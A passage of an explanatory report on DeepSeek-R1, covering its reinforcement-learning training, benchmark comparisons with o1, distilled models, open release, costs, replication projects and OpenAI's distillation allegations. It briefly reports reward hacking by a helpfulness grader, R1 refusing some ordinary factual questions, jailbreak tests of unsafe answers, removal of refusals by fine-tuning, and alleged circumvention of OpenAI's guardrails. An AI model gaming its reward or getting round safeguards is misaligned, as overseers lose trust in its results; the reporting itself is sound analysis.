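Most of the improvement came on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4, and from about 55% to 90% on level 5.

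The model also began to check and revise its own work. While solving an equation, an intermediate version stopped, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back over its steps. DeepSeek featured this passage prominently in the paper, but it is a single transcript. To measure the tendency more broadly, DeepSeek counted uses of ten words associated with second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that the total rose five- to sevenfold during training. The list also included "but" and "however", and the answers were getting longer anyway, so part of the increase may not reflect any new behaviour. The change in the use of "wait" alone is stronger evidence. The model hardly used the word early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more after step 8,000.

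DeepSeek first tried the method on a dense model with 7 billion weights and a mixture of experts with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights, and concluded that the method needs a sufficiently capable base model.

Another experiment complicates that conclusion. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, and reached 22.3% on AIME 2024. Alibaba's own version, fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 7.9%. Qwen2-Math specialises in mathematics, so what a base model has learned may matter as much as its size. DeepSeek chose this model because it was released before o1, so its training data could not have included o1's reasoning.

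DeepSeek also reported two approaches that failed. The first was to reward individual steps of the reasoning. It is hard to define a step and to judge whether each one is correct, and using a neural network as the judge can lead to reward hacking. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to explore possible moves in Go. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough network to guide the search. It cautioned that either approach might still work for someone else, but other developers now had a reason to try the simple method first.

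Outside researchers have since come to accept the main finding, that reinforcement learning alone can produce very high performance. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, quoted one who considered the evidence for this "fairly clear".

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero solved problems well but was not much use as a product. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, probably because V3-Base had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. It was also poor at tasks that software could not mark. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model judges replies to general requests, it won only 24.7% of the comparisons, while V3 won 70.0%. On a test of following explicit instructions, such as a limit on the number of sentences, it scored 46.6% to V3's 86.1%.

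DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages.

The cold-start stage was meant to make the reasoning readable. DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept the answers that were correct and legible. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, and a language model followed their examples to rewrite more. People then checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on these few thousand examples, which also made early reinforcement learning more stable.

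The examples taught R1 to reason in the first person and to end with a summary for the user. DeepSeek warned that this style might lead people to trust the model too much. It wrote that R1's vivid reasoning mainly reflects patterns it had engineered and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

DeepSeek then applied the same reasoning-oriented reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with one more reward to stop the model from mixing languages. The reward was the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the intended language. In a trial on a smaller model, language mixing grew steadily worse without this reward and stayed under control with it. The reward slightly lowered the smaller model's programming score but did not affect its mathematics score.

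**Rejection sampling and fine-tuning.** To broaden the model's abilities, DeepSeek had it write several answers to each question in a large set and kept only the correct ones. For some questions that fixed rules could not mark, V3 compared the answer with a reference solution. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, partly reused from V3's post-training.

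DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on all 800,000 examples instead of continuing to train the model that had written the reasoning. What that model had learned from reinforcement learning therefore passed to the final R1 through its written reasoning. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, or roughly 4.3 billion in total, which is about 0.03 per cent of the size of V3's pre-training data.

**Reinforcement learning for all scenarios.** In the last stage, DeepSeek trained the model to be helpful and to avoid harmful output while continuing to improve its reasoning. It kept the fixed rules for grading problems with checkable answers and used neural networks to grade everything else. Helpfulness was graded on the final summary alone, so that grading interfered less with the reasoning, while harmfulness was graded on the entire response.

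The helpfulness grader caused the reward hacking that DeepSeek had avoided in R1-Zero. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains the order of the stages in similar terms: fixed rules protect reasoning skills while they are fragile, and neural graders become usable only once those skills are well established.

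Scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose over the four stages. R1-Zero solved 17% of them, three successive intermediate versions of R1 solved 23%, 30% and 33%, and the finished model solved 34%. R1 also won 87.6% of the AlpacaEval comparisons. But it did worse than R1-Zero on expert science questions and on Chinese mathematics olympiad problems, where it scored 78.8% to R1-Zero's 88.1%.

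### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024, which was stronger than the one OpenAI had announced in September. DeepSeek tested its own models but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because the o1 API was hard to reach from mainland China. The table covers the English-language, programming and mathematics tests for which DeepSeek had an o1 score.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
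|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics (%) | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, expert science questions (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (Elo rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems (%) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software (%) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
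| Aider Polyglot, editing code (%) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| MMLU, broad academic knowledge (%) | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP, questions about long passages (F1 score) | 91.6 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (%) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 each led on five of the ten tests. Most of the gaps are too small to matter. For example, AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so R1's lead there is less than a fifth of one problem. The clear differences all favour o1, which answered many more factual questions correctly, edited code better and got more of the science questions right. "Roughly matched" is a fair description for mathematics and competitive programming, but o1 was the better model overall.

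Some of these questions, or discussions of them, may have been in R1's training data. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, including about six million passages on mathematics. It admitted that this method misses paraphrases, so scores on tests published before 2024 might be inflated.

AIME 2025 is better evidence because the contest took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of the problems, o1 solved 80% and V3 solved 22%, so R1's gain over V3 on this contest did not come from memorised answers. On the AMC 12, an easier contest from late 2024, R1 scored 143.7 out of 150 and o1 scored 141.0.

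People who used both models also rated them about equally. In Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous replies to their own question and vote for the better one. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in a ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of replies. Gibney reported that in a later test of scientific tasks such as analysing data, R1 offered one of the best combinations of ability and cost, though it was not the most accurate model.

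Reasoning of this kind makes each answer longer and therefore more expensive. DeepSeek tested R1 on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8% of them and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, with more than 18,000 for the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% and wrote an average of 711 tokens. Repeated attempts did not close the gap. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because each attempt started afresh and could not correct earlier mistakes.

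Nature Asia's summary of the paper lists several other weaknesses. DeepSeek had optimised R1 only for Chinese and English, and the model could still mix languages. Its answers depended heavily on the wording of the request. It had improved little at some software engineering tasks, which DeepSeek attributed to a shortage of suitable training questions. R1 also scored lower than V3 on short factual questions in Chinese, 63.7% against 68.0%, mainly because its safety training had taught it to refuse some of them. DeepSeek estimated that R1 would have scored above 70% without that training.

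### The distilled models

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from R1's training to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It did not apply reinforcement learning to these models, although it expected this to improve them substantially.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Codeforces (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
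| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 954 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 1,189 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 1,205 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 1,481 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 1,691 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 1,633 |
| *For comparison:* GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 759 |
| *For comparison:* o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 1,820 |

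The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The 32-billion model has less than a twentieth of R1's weights, yet it beat o1-mini on every test here except Codeforces. Its AIME score was within two percentage points of the score OpenAI had reported for o1 itself in September. Even the 7-billion model beat o1-preview's AIME score of 44.6%.

Compared with GPT-4o, the smaller models were weaker in science than in mathematics. DeepSeek claimed that its 7-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4o across the board, but in its own results that model scored slightly lower on GPQA, a science benchmark. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was three times as accurate as GPT-4o on AIME but far worse at science.

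DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason without training on R1's outputs. It trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size, and also scored lower on every other test. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheaper and works better for small models, but that surpassing the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

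The result also shows that OpenAI had good reason to fear distillation if it revealed o1's chain of thought. DeepSeek fine-tuned an ordinary open-weight model on 800,000 examples that included the reasoning, and that fine-tuning alone gave the model most of the mathematical ability of a frontier reasoning model.

### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released:

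- the weights of R1 and R1-Zero;
- the weights of the six distilled models;
- a paper explaining the training method, including the failed attempts;
- a chatbot and an API for people who did not want to run the model themselves.

DeepSeek put R1 under the MIT License on the same day, so R1 carried none of the use restrictions in V3's original licence. The distilled models are a partial exception because they remain subject to the licences of the Qwen and Llama models they are based on, according to the copy of R1's documentation hosted by the software company Modular.

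DeepSeek also let customers train other models on its API output, and invited them to "distill & commercialize freely". Anyone who ran R1 could read its full chain of thought. OpenAI had withheld o1's weights, training method and raw reasoning, and DeepSeek offered a usable equivalent of each.

DeepSeek's own service has safeguards that the published weights lack. The company checks conversations on its servers for suspicious keywords and has V3 review the ones it flags. To measure the effect of this filter, DeepSeek took questions from its own safety test and added jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to defeat a model's safety training. R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of these questions without the filter and to 4.3% with it. The figure for o1, which DeepSeek could test only together with any filters OpenAI used, was 12.1%. DeepSeek advised developers to build a similar filter, but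 it cannot make anyone who downloads the weights do so.

DeepSeek did not publish the training data, including the questions for reinforcement learning, the cold-start examples and the 800,000 fine-tuning examples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of the model's reasoning, describes R1-Zero's training data as coming "from unknown sources". Later versions of DeepSeek's paper describe the data in more detail, giving the size of each category, some sample entries and the instructions used to generate the data. In the revised version, DeepSeek wrote that it had released the data "to the public at xxx", a placeholder it evidently never replaced with an address. The peer reviewers received the data as an attachment.

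DeepSeek published code for running R1 but not the code or questions used to train it, so anyone who wanted to repeat the work had to produce both. This was not a serious obstacle, because DeepSeek had described the algorithm in full, and mathematics and programming problems with known answers are plentiful. Several groups soon began trying to reproduce the result.

### The reported cost of R1

DeepSeek did not disclose R1's cost in January 2025. It gave a figure in the *Nature* version, again assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

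| Item | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The hours match DeepSeek's description of the runs. It trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours, less than 12 days in total. Both runs used 512 chips, a quarter of the number it had used for V3. The total cost is under a third of the roughly $1 million that Epoch AI had estimated for turning V3 into R1.

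The $294,000 covers only the work of turning V3-Base into a reasoning model. DeepSeek had already counted the cost of training V3-Base in the $5.576 million it reported for V3. Training R1 from scratch would cost about $5.86 million, including V3's pre-training and its extension to longer texts. The work specific to R1-Zero and R1 makes up 5% of that total.

Like the figure for V3, the $294,000 figure leaves out research. The table has no entry for the first trials of the method, which DeepSeek said it ran on a model with 30 billion weights, using Nvidia's older A100 chips. It also omits the smaller models that failed to improve, the abandoned approaches, the six distilled models and the people who checked the data. Finding the method certainly cost more than $294,000, but DeepSeek has not disclosed how much.

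But the smaller sum matters more to a competitor. DeepSeek had published the weights of V3-Base in December, and in the R1 paper it described how to train that model to reason. A company that already had a base model of similar quality could hope to add reasoning for a few hundred thousand dollars of computing.

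## How the capability spread and how its suppliers responded

Microsoft began offering R1 to its cloud customers on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek published the weights. According to Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025), the model joined a catalogue of more than 1,800 others, and customers could get a working API key in under a minute. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. BGR's *Microsoft Just Added DeepSeek R1 To Azure AI Foundry And GitHub* called the move surprising because OpenAI was claiming that DeepSeek had used its data without permission.

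The MIT License lets anyone sell access to the model, so Microsoft did not need DeepSeek's consent to offer it. Amazon and Google also offered DeepSeek's models on their clouds, according to *Heads I Win, Tails I Win*, a briefing from the British think tank Common Wealth. A company that did not want to send its data to China could therefore use R1 through an American supplier.

### What it took to run R1

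Like V3, R1 takes up nearly 700 gigabytes. AI chips work fast only on weights in their own memory, so a fast server needs at least that much memory across its chips. A typical machine has eight Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and the total of 640 gigabytes is too small. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) tested models of R1's size on two larger machines at TNG Technology Consulting, a German firm. One had eight 94-gigabyte H100s (752 gigabytes in total), and the other had eight AMD chips (2,048 gigabytes). Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight would reduce the memory needed to about 340 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy.

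At $3 per chip per hour, a typical cloud price at the time, renting an eight-chip machine cost about $24 an hour, or $17,500 a month. Many universities, companies and government departments could afford that. An individual could run the complete model on the $10,000 server that Zhao and colleagues described, but only at about 20 tokens per second. R1 generated an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem in DeepSeek's test on mathematics competitions, so an average answer would take more than seven minutes at that speed.

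For most individuals, the distilled models were more practical. The 7-billion-weight version needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on a good consumer graphics card. Neowin's *Microsoft brings DeepSeek R1 to Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* reported that Microsoft would bring the 1.5-billion version to some Windows laptops first, then the 7-billion and 14-billion versions.

Serving thousands of people at once still required a data centre with hundreds of chips, like the one DeepSeek used. Common Wealth argued that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out chips, therefore gained from DeepSeek's success, because stronger competition between models leads people to use more AI and so rent more computing. On this view, R1 weakened the companies that sell models. A government without large data centres could replace o1 with R1 and still depend on an American cloud provider.

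### Conditions that no longer bind

People who run R1 on their own computers face no equivalent of the conditions that OpenAI attached to o1. DeepSeek cannot see what they ask, cut off their access or make them use the safety filter from its own service. If DeepSeek finds a dangerous flaw in the model, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot replace the copies people already have.

DeepSeek trained the model to refuse some requests, and the downloaded weights retain that training, but fine-tuning can remove it. Fine-tuning takes considerably more memory than running a model, so removing the refusals is easier with the smaller distilled versions than with R1.

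Customers who rent R1 from a cloud company are subject to that company's conditions. Microsoft said it had tested R1's safety, and it turned on a content filter by default but let customers opt out. A host can also keep records and refuse service. However, customers who dislike one host's terms can switch to another host that offers the same model, so a condition is effective only if every available host imposes it. DeepSeek cannot require hosts to do this, though a government could require it of those in its territory.

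### Reproducing the method

Having a copy of R1 does not give someone the ability to make the next model. Several groups tried to learn how to do that, some starting before R1 came out. Each reproduced something much narrower than R1 or o1, though press reports often described the results as cheap copies of those models.

| Project | Size (weights) | What it reproduced | Stated computing cost | AIME 2024 |
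|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | 3 billion | R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, on one number game | Under $30 | None reported |
| Sky-T1 | 32 billion | Mathematics and programming at about o1-preview's level, by distillation | Under $450 | 43.3% |
| s1 | 32 billion | Mathematics above o1-preview's level, by distillation | Under $50 | 56.7% |
| Open R1 (first step) | 7 billion | DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size | Not stated | 52.7% |
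| *For comparison:* R1 | 671 billion | | $294,000, plus V3-Base | 79.8% |

TinyZero came closest to repeating DeepSeek's central experiment. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a small base model playing Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Software can check a solution instantly, so the reward needs no human judgement. The model learned to try combinations, check them and start again. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the team claimed to have replicated R1, but Pan's quoted statement was only about R1-Zero "in the CountDown game".

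DeepSeek's two small models, by contrast, had not improved meaningfully on AIME. The likely reason is that Countdown is easier. A small model will find a Countdown solution by chance much more often than the answer to an olympiad problem, so training has more successes to reinforce. TinyZero therefore confirmed that the method works and that a student can try it, but it did not produce a general reasoning model.

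Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) appeared on 15 January, five days before R1's release, so Sky-T1 could not have been a reproduction of R1. NovaSky, the Berkeley team that built it, explains in *Sky-T1* that it collected reasoning from QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model that Alibaba had released in 2024. The team discarded wrong answers, had GPT-4o-mini tidy the rest, and fine-tuned an ordinary Qwen model on 17,000 examples. Training took 19 hours on eight H100s.

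In the team's tests, Sky-T1 scored 43.3% on AIME and o1-preview scored 40.0%, though OpenAI had reported 44.6% for o1-preview. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Sky-T1 scored 56.8%, far below o1-preview's 75.2%. Campus Technology wrote that Sky-T1 outshone o1, a stronger model that the team did not include in its comparison. Still, reasoning near o1-preview's level in mathematics was already available in open weights before R1. DeepSeek raised that level considerably and published a method for reaching it without copying another developer's reasoning model.

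Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest method that would work. They gathered 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each. They then removed questions that two ordinary Qwen models could solve and chose 1,000 of the rest from 50 subject areas, favouring those that had produced long reasoning. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU hours. Gizmodo reported the work under the headline *New AI reasoning model rivaling OpenAI trained on less than $50*.

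The researchers also made the model reason for longer. Each time it was about to stop, their software blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work and find a mistake. This raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The benefit levelled off after about six repetitions, and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into loops.

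The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on a random 1,000 gave an AIME score of 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% and took 394 GPU hours. Correctness mattered surprisingly little, since an automated grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the final set to be right. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that the Qwen model had already learned a great deal of reasoning in pre-training and that the examples only activated it. If so, the $50 covered only the last step, not Alibaba's training of Qwen, Google's training of Gemini, or the work of collecting and selecting the examples. The model also fell well short of R1 and of DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size, which scored 72.6% after training on 800 times as many examples.

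Sky-T1 and s1 did not need o1's hidden chain of thought because Alibaba had published a reasoning model and Google let API customers collect the reasoning of another. OpenAI could protect the particular way o1 worked by hiding its reasoning, but it could not keep examples of good reasoning scarce once other suppliers were providing them.

Hugging Face's *Open R1* was the most ambitious of the four projects. The company, which runs the main website for sharing open models, set out to rebuild everything DeepSeek had left out of its release. It planned to copy the distilled models first, then R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally the whole multi-stage process. It announced on 26 May 2025 that the first step was complete. It had published 350,000 verified examples of R1's reasoning and trained a 7-billion-weight model on them. That model roughly matched DeepSeek's, scoring 52.7% on AIME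 against 51.3% for DeepSeek's, but 89.0% on MATH-500 against 93.5%. Hugging Face has not marked the other two steps as complete on the project page.

Hugging Face retested DeepSeek's six distilled models and reproduced the reported results reasonably well. Its scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, were all within about two percentage points of DeepSeek's. The differences on AIME were larger, up to seven points for the 70-billion-weight model. Hugging Face attributed them mostly to the small number of problems and to how many answers each side had sampled.

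The four groups showed that the last steps towards a reasoning model were cheap for anyone who had an open base model and, in three of the four cases, another model's reasoning to start from. None of them trained a model of R1's size with reinforcement learning.

### Models built from the published weights

Other developers modified DeepSeek's weights. The Chinese company Skywork continued training the distilled 32-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning, a step DeepSeek had expected to help but had left to others. Skywork reported that this raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 72.9% to 79.7%, compared with 79.8% for R1. It also reported scores of 69.0% on AIME 2025 and 63.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 70.0% and 65.9% for R1. At two bytes per weight, the new model needs 64 gigabytes, so a single H100 can hold a model with nearly R1's ability in mathematics and programming.

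Klagges and colleagues made a new full-size model without any training. R1 and the March 2025 version of V3 both descend from V3-Base and have identical structures, so each table of weights in one model has a counterpart in the other. Mixing them takes only a weighted average:

W = (1 − λ) × W(V3) + λ × W(R1)

The researchers varied R1's share, λ, from 0 to 1, and every combination they tried produced a working model. Reasoning ability rose gradually with R1's share, but reasoning behaviour appeared suddenly at a share of about 0.504, above which the model usually marked off a chain of thought before its answer, as R1 does.

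The released version, R1T-Chimera, combined the selectable experts from R1 with everything else from V3. It performed about as well as R1 on a narrow measure, an average of AIME 2024 and a test of general conversation. It also wrote 40% fewer tokens, which makes each answer correspondingly cheaper. Customers of o1 could not have attempted anything similar, because a merge requires the model's weights and they could buy only its output.

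### Prices and the fall in Nvidia's shares

Both OpenAI and DeepSeek charged API customers for the chain of thought as well as the answer, so the price of output mattered most. These were the launch prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 |

OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1 as DeepSeek charged for R1, for both input and output tokens. The 8,793 tokens that R1 needed for an average competition problem cost about 2 cents from DeepSeek and would have cost 53 cents at o1's price. This gap does not measure the difference in running costs, because OpenAI had been the only seller of a model at that level and could charge more for it, while anyone with enough chips could run R1 and undercut a high price.

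Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% on Monday 27 January 2025, cutting its market value by roughly $600 billion. DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded free app in the United States the weekend before. Common Wealth attributed the fall to fear that developers who need fewer chips per model will buy fewer chips. It called the drop an overreaction that investors partly corrected over the following days.

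The fall in Nvidia's share price is weak evidence of what R1 did to the value of AI models. Nvidia sells chips, and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares to show how investors now viewed its lead. DeepSeek had also published V3's training cost a month earlier, so the main change was in public attention. The feared drop in demand for chips has not happened so far. Reasoning models use more computing for each answer. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion for 2026.

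### OpenAI's response

OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on 31 January 2025. It cost twice as much as R1 but less than a tenth as much as o1, and people without a paid subscription could use it in ChatGPT. OpenAI had announced the model in December and planned to release it around the end of January, so the release was probably not a response to DeepSeek. R1 may have influenced the price, though OpenAI did not say so.

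The effect on OpenAI's secrecy is easier to trace. On the day OpenAI released o3-mini, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and several colleagues answered questions on Reddit. Altman promised a more detailed view of the models' reasoning and credited R1 with changing the company's thinking. Kevin Weil, then chief product officer, said that showing all of the reasoning would lead competitors to distill it. This confirmed what OpenAI had meant by "competitive advantage" when it announced o1. A week later, OpenAI began showing fuller summaries of o3-mini's reasoning but still withheld the raw text.

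Somebody also asked whether OpenAI would consider publishing weights. Altman replied that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all of his colleagues agreed and that changing the strategy was not the highest priority.

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Both came with a permissive licence and a visible chain of thought. The larger model had 117 billion weights and ran on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while the smaller one needed only 16 gigabytes of memory. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger model came close to o4-mini, a reasoning model that it had started selling in April. Within eleven months of announcing o1, OpenAI was giving away a level of reasoning that it had once sold only under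 supervision. It still kept its best models closed, including GPT-5, which it launched on 7 August.

### How much people used it

A free substitute weakens a supplier's position only if customers would switch to it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". By contrast, they considered two newer Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's annual revenue of more than $65 billion.

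They made the remark in passing and gave no figures for R1, and taken literally it is surely wrong. TNG used R1T-Chimera, a version of R1, for its own work, and by late May 2025 the model was processing almost 5 billion tokens a day on Chutes, a company that hosted it, according to Klagges and colleagues. At DeepSeek's price for R1, 5 billion output tokens would have cost only about $11,000. Cloutier and colleagues reported that Fireworks, another host, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in 2026, about 8,000 times as many. Chimera was only one of many versions of R1, so this comparison is not conclusive, but it fits a milder claim that people used R1, though probably not for much work that they would have paid o1's prices for.

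Use of Chinese open-weight models later grew. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that these models' share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from less than 2% at the end of 2024 to about 61% by 2026. Their opinion piece, which argued against American export controls, did not explain how the figures were calculated. The 61% covers only the most popular models, so it may not be comparable with the earlier figure.

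OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers use models from many companies through one API, so its traffic is a good sign of what developers choose when they can switch easily. It is a poor measure of the whole market because it leaves out ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, most use through large clouds such as Microsoft's, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Leaving out ChatGPT and direct purchases understates the popularity of closed models, and leaving out people who run models themselves understates that of open ones.

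OpenRouter also counts tokens, and a token from a cheap model earns its supplier much less than one from an expensive model. If the other 39% of tokens cost 27 times as much each, the ratio between o1 and R1 at launch, the Chinese models would account for 61% of the tokens but about 5% of the spending. The real ratio in 2026 was probably different, but as long as closed models cost more, a majority of tokens may be a small minority of spending. Low prices also encourage developers to use more tokens.

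Little of this growth can be due to R1 itself, which newer models had overtaken well before 2026. Governments also built on other Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser noted that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both use Alibaba's Qwen as their base, as does a model published by the city government of Rio de Janeiro. OpenRouter's figures don't include any use of these models on the governments' own computers.

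## How far DeepSeek depended on American models and chips

DeepSeek trained R1 on chips from the American company Nvidia, and OpenAI alleges that it also used the output of OpenAI's models. American companies and officials might have lengthened their lead by cutting off DeepSeek's access to either, especially if DeepSeek could not have built R1 without it. The evidence that DeepSeek depended on American chips is much stronger than the evidence that it depended on American models.

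### OpenAI's allegation and the House report

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models. Days after R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish that evidence. OpenAI and Microsoft also began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by OODA Loop.

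A committee of Congress later gave a fuller account. On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy leading American models. The committee wrote that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels. It also quoted a written statement from OpenAI, which made four claims:

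- DeepSeek employees got around guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning.
- Some of R1's reasoning structures and phrases resemble those of OpenAI's models.
- DeepSeek employees used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data.
- DeepSeek probably also used leading open models to create synthetic data.

The committee published no account records or samples of the extracted text, and it kept OpenAI's statement on file. The passage it quoted does not give the amount of data or the dates. The committee's other witnesses were American industry leaders. They expressed "high confidence" in the allegation, but their companies compete with DeepSeek.

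The resemblance in phrasing is weak evidence, because people post many of ChatGPT's answers on the web, and a model trained on web pages can pick up their style even if its developer has no OpenAI account. The claims about guardrails and grading are more serious, and OpenAI could presumably support them from its own records.

Politicians and policy advocates were soon stating the allegation as fact. In the press release for its own report, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee dropped the words "highly likely" and said that DeepSeek's model "was trained using material unlawfully obtained" from American models. The only rules it had cited on this point were OpenAI's terms of use, and breaking a contract is not necessarily a crime. In testimony to the committee a year later, Yusuf Mahmood wrote that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation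 attack "in early 2025" to create R1. That date is almost certainly wrong, because DeepSeek had already used an R1-series model to train V3 in 2024.

### DeepSeek's answer

According to Gibney, referees' comments during the peer review of DeepSeek's *Nature* paper led the company to clarify what kinds of data it had used. In the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, the company says that V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that V3-Base might have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, through answers they had generated that appeared on some of those pages, but denies deliberately adding such text during the "cooldown", the final part of pre-training.

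V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. The OpenAI answers in its pre-training data must therefore have come from older models, which did not reason at length as o1 does.

DeepSeek also says that the help in later stages of training came from its own models. R1-Zero and V3 supplied the cold-start examples and did some of the grading, and V2.5 wrote programs that generated test cases for programming problems. If this description is complete, OpenAI's models neither supplied R1's reasoning examples nor graded its answers.

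DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot confirm that its description of the data is complete. Its denial about OpenAI's text covers only pre-training, and the description does not address the allegations about employees' accounts.

Other groups have at least shown that the method works without copied reasoning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, lists several models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had used in its own small-scale test, and scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's version. A 7-billion-weight model from Xiaomi reached 56.4%. Both models are far smaller than R1, and their base models may themselves have learned from AI-written text. These results make it plausible that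 DeepSeek did not need to copy o1, but they can't rule out copying.

### What could be copied from o1

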